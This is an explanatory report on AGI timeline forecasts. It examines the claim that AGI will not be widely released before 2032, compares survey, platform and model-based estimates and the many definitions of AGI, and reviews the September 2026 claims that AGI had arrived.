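# Will AGI be widely released before 2032? What researchers estimate and how they reach their dates

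## What does the claim about 2032 say, and where does the year come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. No one knows when it will arrive, but many people publish estimates, known as AGI timelines. On Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' forecasts, the middle estimate moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that estimates from expert surveys and from models based on computing power had also moved earlier.

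Some people claim that researchers do not expect AGI to be widely released before 2032. No study or report appears to make the claim in those words. The nearest match is a forum post from October 2025, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, in which Bouchard (2025) saw "essentially no chance" that anyone would develop AGI within seven years, that is, by 2032. But the post is a personal view, which Bouchard describes as a somewhat rough draft, and it is about building AGI rather than releasing it.

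The claim does not specify whose views count, what "expect" means, what AGI is, what "widely released" means, or why the cutoff is 2032.

### Which researchers, which system, released to whom

"Researchers" can mean different groups. AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and analysed 1,580 replies. As a group, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist by 2042. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report on the survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the replies date from December 2024, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at such venues.

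A much smaller poll points the other way. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. In total, 66% placed AGI before the end of 2031. A sample of 103 is weak evidence against one of 1,580, but most of this group would reject the claim if it were about building AGI.

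The definition of AGI matters just as much. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said something similar. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. By contrast, AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and got a 50% chance by 2098. Sarma and colleagues describe the target of these surveys in their summary as machines that outperform people at every task. In a later chapter they describe it as machines that do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a far lower bar.

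Few forecasts address wide release, meaning that the general public or any paying customer can use the system. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Companies then build it into widely used products and workflows. Finally, productivity, jobs or national security change measurably. Most forecasting methods try to predict when the capability will first exist, but legal, regulatory or strategic constraints could keep a finished system from the public for some time.

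The wording of a question can determine which stage a date refers to. Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", which could happen before the system is released. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a long-term panel of AI experts, defined AGI as a "commercially available" system in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, which is closer to a release.

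AGI has to be built before it can be released, so the chance of wide release before 2032 is at most the chance that AGI is built before 2032. The claim that AGI will not be widely released before 2032 is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it will not be built by then, and evidence that it will be built by then does not automatically refute the claim about release.

### What a median date means

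"Expect" is the most ambiguous word in the claim. 80,000 Hours (2025), a careers organisation that writes about AI, has argued that AGI could be here by 2030 and also that there is a good chance it won't be. These statements are consistent because a serious forecast is a probability distribution. It gives every possible date some share of the total probability, and a single year only summarises it.

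Suppose that a forecaster has 100 points to spread over the possible arrival dates of AGI, and does it like this. (The numbers are invented.)

| When AGI arrives | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 8 |
| 2028 | 14 | 22 |
| 2029 | 12 | 34 |
| 2030 | 9 | 43 |
| 2031 | 7 | 50 |
| 2032–2040 | 20 | 70 |
| 2041–2099 | 10 | 80 |
| 2100 or later, or never | 20 | 100 |

The median date is the point at which the running total reaches 50, here the start of 2032. A journalist could fairly write that this forecaster's median is 2032. Yet half of the points lie on earlier years. The forecaster thinks AGI before 2032 exactly as likely as not, and nobody would call a coin toss an expectation of tails. So a median of 2032 does not support "not before 2032". A forecast that did support it would have a small running total at the end of 2031, perhaps 5 or 10 points. (If the median falls later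 in the year, say in September 2032, the chance before January is a little under half, which changes nothing important.)

The median also differs from the mode, which is the most likely year, the one with the most points. In the table the mode is 2028, more than three years before the median. Seventy-eight points lie after 2028, so the forecaster can call it the most likely year and still think that AGI will probably come later. The mode can fall well before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates, as this one does.

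A conditional forecast assumes something else first, for example that AGI arrives before 2100. Applying that assumption to the table removes the 20 points in the last row. Of the remaining 80, 50 lie before 2032, so the conditional chance is 50/80, or 62.5%. The conditional median is 2030, when the running total passes 40, half of the remaining points. Quoting that date without the condition therefore makes AGI look closer than the forecaster believes it is. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts for a conditional forecast of this kind. They estimated how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then gave the year in which they expected this if it happened. The median answer was 2050. For an expert who gave that year but was not certain of the condition, the unconditional chance by 2050 is below one half.

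If the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of being built before 2032, and a system built by then an 80% chance of also being widely released by then, the chance of wide release before 2032 is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. "Probably not before 2032" would be a fair summary of that forecast, but "not before 2032" would be a poor one because it leaves out the 40% chance.

### Where 2032 may come from

Several published figures could have supplied the year, though the link to the claim is conjecture in each case.

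- A Metaculus median: a copy of the AGI question from 15 March 2026, kept by the reference site Longterm Wiki, has September 2032 as the current estimate.
- A press account: Observer (2026) reported that the authors of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, had moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032.
- A survey result: a comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a researcher survey as giving a 25% chance by 2032 of AI that can do all tasks better than a human.

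The year 2032 falls at a different point in each of these forecasts. On Metaculus it is the median, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that in February 2026 the platform's users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. In the Observer's account 2032 is the late end of the range, so "not before 2032" contradicts that forecast. The survey figure supports the claim best, because a 25% chance by 2032 leaves a 75% chance that it comes later or never. But the survey still gives one chance in four for a very demanding kind of AI, and it concerns what machines can do rather than what companies release.

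Older forecasts supported the claim more strongly. In a review that drew on a 2022 survey, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, averaged five models and got a 10% chance by 2032, with a median of 2089. It gave half the weight to a model that compares the computing power available for AI with that of the human brain. According to Sarma and colleagues, analysts who have since updated such models with newer data get central dates around 2030, so the old average poorly reflects current forecasts.

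Bouchard's argument also draws on the finding, often cited in discussions of dates, that around three quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up present language models will lead to AGI. This finding is about method and includes no year. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 46.6% thought it already existed or would within two years. Some respondents may well have held both views.

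### How 2034 became a date for AGI

People tend to repeat forecast dates without saying whether they are medians, modes or something else. *AI 2027* is a well-documented example. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, published the scenario with colleagues in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027. One co-author explained at the time, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he considered most likely. His median had already moved to 2028, and others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

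In December 2025 the group released a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. The Guardian covered the revision, and other outlets followed. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's story, gave the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive domain. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the group as "backpedaling".

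Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a correction. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, had compared the old modes with the new medians and so overstated the change. The group also switched its public model to Kokotajlo's settings, because the earlier default, his colleague Eli Lifland's settings, had caused confusion. The press had reported a forecast of coding automation in the early 2030s, but Kokotajlo's own median was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained that by April 2026 he had moved it up to mid-2028. In August the same three reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that their timelines had become slightly shorter again.

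On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Later in the article, Voss applies 2034 to superintelligence, as the January reports had done. The comparison of the two years again treats a mode and a median as the same kind of number. Voss dates the revision to January but presents it as Kokotajlo's current position ("Now he's moved it"), even though Kokotajlo had since made two updates in the opposite direction. A reader who saw only the headline would have thought Kokotajlo's date for AGI was years later than it was.

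The gap widened four weeks later, on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI system that could replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They based this on a new estimate by METR, which measures AI abilities, of how much AI was speeding up work at the AI company Anthropic. Zvi disputes the forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Whoever is right, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' October date for AGI was not 2034.

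Other figures have been misreported in similar ways. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) calls the Metaculus median the "median expert estimate", though Metaculus does not select its forecasters for expertise in AI. In its headline for *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, ViveUSA promises to give the year in which AI will take control. The year it gives, 2047, is when an earlier AI Impacts survey put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 50%. The article acknowledges that this is different from AI taking control.

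### The kinds of estimate

Sarma and colleagues give a useful overview of the methods behind such dates, though they disclose that language models drafted most of the text under their direction and that they then checked and revised it. They cover the first four kinds of estimate below and also treat AI companies' huge investments as an indirect signal.

- Surveys put the same questions to many researchers. The respondents know the technology, but few have a record as forecasters, and a change of wording can move the median by decades.
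- Panels and platforms collect forecasts repeatedly, from chosen experts or from anyone who signs up. Platforms react to news within days or weeks. They also need conditions that someone can check, and these may set a lower bar for AGI than a survey does.
- Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Neither a breakthrough nor a plateau is visible in the curve beforehand.
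- Models add a mechanism, for instance AI systems that speed up AI research. Their builders have to state their assumptions openly, and modest changes to some of these shift the result by years or even decades.
- Individual judgment is what most headlines report. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away and by October 2026 had moved to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He may know things that outsiders do not, but a bare date gives them no calculation to check.

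## What counts as AGI in each estimate, and how far does the definition move the date?

Every date for AGI depends on how the forecaster defines it, and the quoted estimates use at least nine definitions. Two come from AI Impacts surveys conducted in 2016 and 2023, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) report. The surveys asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and full automation of labour, which concerns whole occupations. Two more come from questions on Metaculus, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the criteria of the harder Metaculus question. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) uses a definition loose enough to cover all fifteen forecasts on its chart.

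Three more definitions come from business. OpenAI wrote one into its charter in 2018. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a profit threshold in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. METR's *AGI* lists a growth threshold that goes back to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

| Definition | Wording | Physical work? | Low cost? | Reliability? | Ability or use? |
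|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Yes | Cheaper than people | Implied by "better" | Ability: "Think feasibility, not adoption" |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Yes | Cheaper than people | Implied by "better" | Ability |
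| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes tests of conversation, common sense, school maths and an Atari game | No | No | Only in the conversation test | Ability, publicly announced |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | "a single unified software system" that passes four tests | Yes, one assembly job | No | Only in the conversation test | Ability, publicly announced |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Outperforms "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks | No | At most five times the cost of human labour | Implied by the comparison | Ability, in a system on sale |
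| FutureSearch | "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans" | No | Cheaper than people | Implied by "quality" | Ability |
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Not stated | Not stated | Implied by "highly autonomous" | Ability |
| Profit (OpenAI and Microsoft) | Technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits | No | Indirectly | Indirectly | Use, in effect, since profits need customers |
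| Growth (Nadella) | The world economy grows by 10% a year | Not stated, but hard to do without | Indirectly | Indirectly | Use |

The definitions in the table differ most on whether they include physical work. HLMI includes plumbing and surgery, while the Forecasting Research Institute and FutureSearch definitions cover only desk work. OpenAI's charter falls somewhere in between, because "most" economically valuable work could exclude much manual labour, depending on how one counts the value.

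The definitions are vague about reliability. Metaculus requires a system to pass its conversation test "reliably" but accepts a single well-designed demonstration. Definitions that compare machines with workers imply reliability, since a strong professional would not botch one job in five, but none of them specifies an error rate. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, ran into this problem in September 2026 when he asked GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's previous model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. He told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that the model completed the task but he had to watch over it for three hours. With that much supervision, it is doubtful that the model automated the labour.

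Accounts of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition differ over what the 90% refers to. In some, the system must outperform people in 90% of occupations. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* is stricter because it applies the 90% to the tasks within every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation that AI is slow to master, perhaps psychotherapy, could therefore delay the date. A footnote to the same article loosely paraphrases the definition as "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical tasks, which raises the standard of comparison and drops the condition about occupations. The survey also fixes the professional's performance at its 2025 level, so workers who improve with AI's help do not raise the standard. The panel's majority opinion decides whether the definition has been met, so no test is required.

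METR uses a similar definition: AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". METR includes complex projects lasting months in that work, so a system that does only short jobs well would not qualify. None of the nine definitions explicitly requires the ability to complete such long projects.

### What Metaculus would accept

Metaculus replaces the general idea of AGI with tests that someone can check. To count as weakly general AI, a single system has to do four things:

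- Pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot contest. Judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to. (In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", what is too big?)
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages.
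- Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, counted three of these as met by February 2026, with only the game left. He is probably right in substance, but he credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, while Metaculus requires one system to meet all four criteria. Later models can very likely manage both the schemas and the exam, so the Turing test is the doubtful case. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called it the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge trying to catch the machine out. The game may be within reach too, but a company gains little from working on a 1980s Atari game to settle a forecasting question.

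The question about the first general AI system has harder criteria, again four, and again for one system.

- A two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. This is uncertain. In the 2025 experiment that Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, conversations lasted only about five minutes. Two hours with a determined judge is much harder, partly because a machine can give itself away by knowing too much.
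- At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in a large multiple-choice exam that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled. Current systems have probably met this, or are very close.
- At least 90% at the first attempt on the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises. This too has probably been within reach for some time. OpenAI reports that its newest model scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and interview exercises are far easier.
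- Robotic assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. No public demonstration by such a system is known.

The model car holds the date back more than anything else on the list. A company could automate all of its office work and the question would stay open until somebody connected the same system to a pair of robot arms and handed it a kit. Yet the criteria are also lax in a way that is easy to miss. They include no long project, no limit on cost and no comparison with a professional at work, so a system could pass all four and still be unable to hold down a job. A Metaculus date can therefore be too late or too early for someone who cares about office work. (Forecasters may also be answering the general idea of AGI, whatever the small print says.)

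### Definitions by money

The profit threshold is precise, but it measures the wrong thing because profit depends on competition as well as ability. Kahn traces the threshold to a report by The Information that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was far from that in 2025, when it reportedly took in $13 billion and burned $8 billion in cash. Halperin thinks that rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave them like Uber and Lyft, which earn money without the margins of Google or Apple. Two companies could both build AGI and still miss the threshold because competition kept their profits down. A company can also earn large sums without building AGI, as Nvidia did when it took in $96 billion in revenue in a single quarter of 2026 by selling chips.

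Growth of 10% a year would be a much more convincing sign that something had changed, but it would come late, because businesses have to adopt a system before it can affect output. Halperin looks for earlier signs in real interest rates (rates after inflation). His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real rates, so they would be near 10% if investors expected growth of 10%. They are far below that, although Roytburg reports that they have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres. Halperin also cites work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. This is decent evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth soon,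 but much weaker evidence about whether a machine could do most office work by 2032.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman greeted it with "welcome to the AGI era", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. Three days later Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived.

Brockman was more careful. The AGI Society quotes him as saying he thought AGI was here, but he qualified this with "for me personally". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he agreed that the meaning of AGI was unsettled. Another interview, excerpted in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, suggests what he counts as AGI. He expected it within a couple of years and described it as still "jagged", meaning uneven across tasks, but able to do almost any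 intellectual task that people do on a computer.

Huang used a definition of AGI in March that he did not mention in September. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang answered that AGI by that test had already been achieved. He added that Fridman had not said the company must keep its value. In the same conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Huang's company sells chips, and his September post promoted its hardware. By Roytburg's count, the post was the third time he had declared that AGI had been achieved.

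Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, following a film well enough to laugh at the right moments, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.

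Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from a business consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It notes that he helped develop an earlier definition, the one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The criticism is fair for the last item on Marcus's list, because very few well-educated adults could win an Oscar for a screenplay, and a test that nearly everyone would fail is a poor test of human-level ability. But the weakness of that item doesn't support Huang's claim, which he made without offering a test.

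The best evidence on Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The system has to work out both the goal and how to reach it, and people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two runs differed in the harness, the software around a model that controls what it receives and remembers.

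A game takes many separate requests to the model. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and Astra scored 62.7%. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Memory appears to explain most of the gap, because Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported something similar for the company's previous model about five weeks earlier.

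Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models, since every model gets the same Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares it with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and says TNW's earlier coverage was wrong to compare the 7.8% with 99.9%. The 99.9% score is more defensible for comparing Astra with people than its critics allow, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago and the Provider Adapter gives the model something similar. ARC Prize, however, believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

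Even a score of 99.9% would not meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI, a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra did well on efficiency, needing fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter. But the games don't show that it can acquire any skill, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

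Cost is a further obstacle under some definitions. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817. The Forecasting Research Institute caps the cost at five times the human fee, which here is about $65 per game. The run would have had to cover nearly 300 games to stay within that cap, almost certainly far more than the test set contains.

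The AGI Society looked beyond this benchmark and compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's in 1950. It found that no test is generally accepted and that nobody had tried Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. It also pointed out that what several systems can do together is not evidence that any one of them is general. Within days of the launch, OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

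Astra plausibly comes close to meeting one of the nine definitions in the table, Metaculus's weakly general AI. It has not shown the physical abilities that HLMI, full automation and the other Metaculus question require, or produced the profits or growth that others require. The charter's definition and FutureSearch's are harder to judge. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. People might also fail some of the tasks Astra failed, but these scores are still hard to reconcile with Brockman's "almost any" computer task, and even harder to reconcile with beating the 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation. On the published evidence, AGI had not arrived by September 2026 under any definition that a major survey or panel uses.

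### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

The definition can move the most distant dates by decades. The AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, is 2042. Its date for the automation of every occupation is 2098, 56 years later. Yet an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see which occupation would be left once HLMI arrived. Since the two definitions describe nearly the same world, most of the gap must come from how people interpret the words. Perhaps they picture a surgeon or a judge when they read "occupation" and something smaller when they read "task". Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full automation date moved 48 years earlier, which also suggests that the later date was never very firm.

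The definitions also differ in the kinds of work they cover. A forecaster who expects software to advance quickly and robots slowly should give HLMI a much later date than FutureSearch's definition, which is about cognitive labour.

Definitions explain only part of the difference between forecasts. FutureSearch tried to hold the definition constant, yet its chart still runs from 2026 to 2046 to fit the forecasters' medians and the uncertainty around them. FutureSearch concedes that the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some forecasters, and it includes Metaculus, whose main AGI question requires the model car. Even so, a good part of that range must reflect disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The same forecasters also change their dates without changing their definitions. Most of those who updated during 2025 moved their dates later, and everyone who updated between January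 and April 2026 moved them earlier.

When two estimates differ by fifty years, it is usually because they are about different things or because the question was asked differently. A gap of five or ten years between people who both define AGI as AI that can do office work is more likely to be a real disagreement.

### The case for dropping the term

Some computer scientists avoid the term "AGI" because they think nobody can define or measure it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it "a very sloppy term", and TechRadar reports that Huang dismissed it as effectively meaningless shortly before he said AGI had arrived. The vagueness also lets companies claim progress towards a goal that nobody can check.

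When Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term "AGI" in the early 2000s, he and his collaborators wanted to distinguish systems that could handle many kinds of problem from those that could do only one. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions; a pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. He considers the early language models AGI because they were general, even though they were barely articulate. By that definition, the claim about 2032 was already wrong when it was made. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees because today's systems need to read the entire internet, and he thinks a truly intelligent system should learn from much less. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because the two researchers define AGI differently.

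Measurement can replace some of the argument about what counts as AGI. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, proposed testing AI systems on ten faculties, such as memory, learning and social cognition, and comparing each result with those of a representative sample of adults. *A Definition of AGI* also divides intelligence into ten areas, and GPT-5 scored 57% on its scale in 2025. Scores for each area show where a system is weak, which a single yes-or-no judgment does not. Forecasters can also predict specific, measurable events without agreeing on what intelligence is. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, also asks when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success.

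People ask about AGI because they want to know when machines could replace most human work, and no single benchmark, such as completing eight-hour software tasks, measures that. Dropping the term would also make new estimates harder to compare with surveys that have used much the same question since 2016. It seems better to keep the term and reject any date given without a definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is the closest fit for a claim about wide release before 2032, because it requires a system that customers can buy but does not require robots.

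## What do surveys of AI researchers find?

AI Impacts has asked researchers almost the same questions about human-level AI four times since 2016. In its latest survey, from December 2024, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2042, which implies a roughly one in four chance of HLMI before 2032. The median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, which implies about a 6% chance before 2032. A small poll from October 2026 produced much earlier dates, partly because its question was about an easier milestone.

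### How AI Impacts gets from answers to a date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 survey in detail. AI Impacts started with about 21,800 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research in 2022, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 whose invitations did not bounce, 2,778 (15%) replied. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid especially attracting people with strong views about AGI. AI Impacts offered participants $50 or the equivalent because a trial had found that payment raised the response rate.

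Each respondent answered only some of the questions, and chance decided which. Chance also decided the form of the HLMI question:

- Half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until HLMI would be that likely.
- The other half saw three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible within each.

AI Impacts asked both halves to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

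Each respondent's three answers don't give a probability for every year, so AI Impacts fits a curve to them. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two numbers determine each curve. The shape controls how slowly it starts, and the scale stretches it over more or fewer years. AI Impacts then averages all the curves, year by year. The year in which the average reaches 50% is the median date that newspapers quote.

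Suppose that a researcher in October 2023 gives HLMI a 10% chance within 6 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 45. (The answers are invented.) A gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 12 years comes close to all three. Its formula, with *t* as the number of years since the survey, is

P(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/12) × e^(−*t*/12)

| Years after the survey | Researcher's answer | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|
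| 6 | 10% | 9% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 45 | 90% | 89% |
| 8.2 (the start of 2032) | None | 15% |

So this researcher gives HLMI a 15% chance before 2032 without ever having mentioned that year.

If this researcher had two colleagues, an enthusiast who gave a 60% chance of HLMI by the start of 2032 and a sceptic who gave 1%, a survey of the three would report the average, about 25%, even though the middle estimate is only 15%. The early part of an average curve depends heavily on the people who expect HLMI soon, so a group figure of 25% does not mean that a typical researcher believes 25%.

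### The four surveys since 2016

*Thousands of AI Authors* gives the results up to 2023, and *Portfolio* gives the results of the fourth survey. The table shows the years in which the average curve reaches 50%.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Years ahead | Every occupation | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
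| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

(Portfolio has 2059 for the 2022 survey, probably because of rounding.)

Over six years, the HLMI date hardly changed, while the date for occupations moved 28 years further into the future. Both dates then became much earlier within fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months, which is the obvious explanation, though the surveys cannot prove it.

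A change in the sample does not explain the shift. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2016 and 2022 surveys asked nearly identical questions of researchers who had published at the same two conferences. The 2023 survey added four more venues, but the 58% of its respondents who had published at the original two gave much the same answers as the rest. The change in the HLMI date was also far too large to be sampling noise (*p* = 0.0001 among people who gave years for fixed probabilities). A similar survey by other researchers in 2019 reworded too many questions for its results to belong in the table.

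For the fourth survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The answers were 21 months old when the results came out in September 2026, and the respondents had not seen GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra when they answered. The HLMI date moved five years earlier in the fourteen months between the third and fourth surveys. If opinion had kept moving at that pace, a survey in late 2026 would give a date in the mid-2030s, but two surveys are too few to establish a pace.

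### The chance before 2032

A median of 2042 doesn't determine how much probability lies before 2032, which is what matters for the claim. The forum comment that may have supplied the year 2032 cites a survey that gave a 25% chance by then. That is close to the 2023 results. In the 2023 survey, the chance of HLMI was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives 20% in 2032. A constant chance of about 2.8% a year fits both points and gives 21% by the start of 2032 and 23% by its end. The true average curve could easily be a few percentage points higher, so 25% is plausible.

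In the newer survey, HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 18 years. By the same calculation, that is a constant chance of about 3.8% a year, or roughly 24% by the start of 2032. This estimate is based on the median and assumes that the curve kept its shape.

Respondents in 2023 gave a 10% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. This implies a chance below 10% before 2032, or about 6% if the chance is the same every year. Under the same assumption, the later survey's median of 2098 also gives about 6%.

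"Probably not before 2032" is a fair summary of what the researchers expected, since their figures put the odds against HLMI by then at about three to one. A flat "not before 2032" is fair only for the question about occupations. Neither question matches the claim exactly. The researchers would presumably have given a higher chance to AGI that does only office work, and a lower one to the wide release of HLMI.

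### Why the wording moves the date

The two forms of the HLMI question produced very different answers in 2023. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed periods put it 34 years away. Respondents were assigned a form at random, so the difference must come from the wording. One plausible reason is caution. Someone asked for the probability of HLMI within ten years may give a small number to be safe, whereas someone asked for the year when the chance reaches 10% may name one quite close. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers and falls between their separate estimates.

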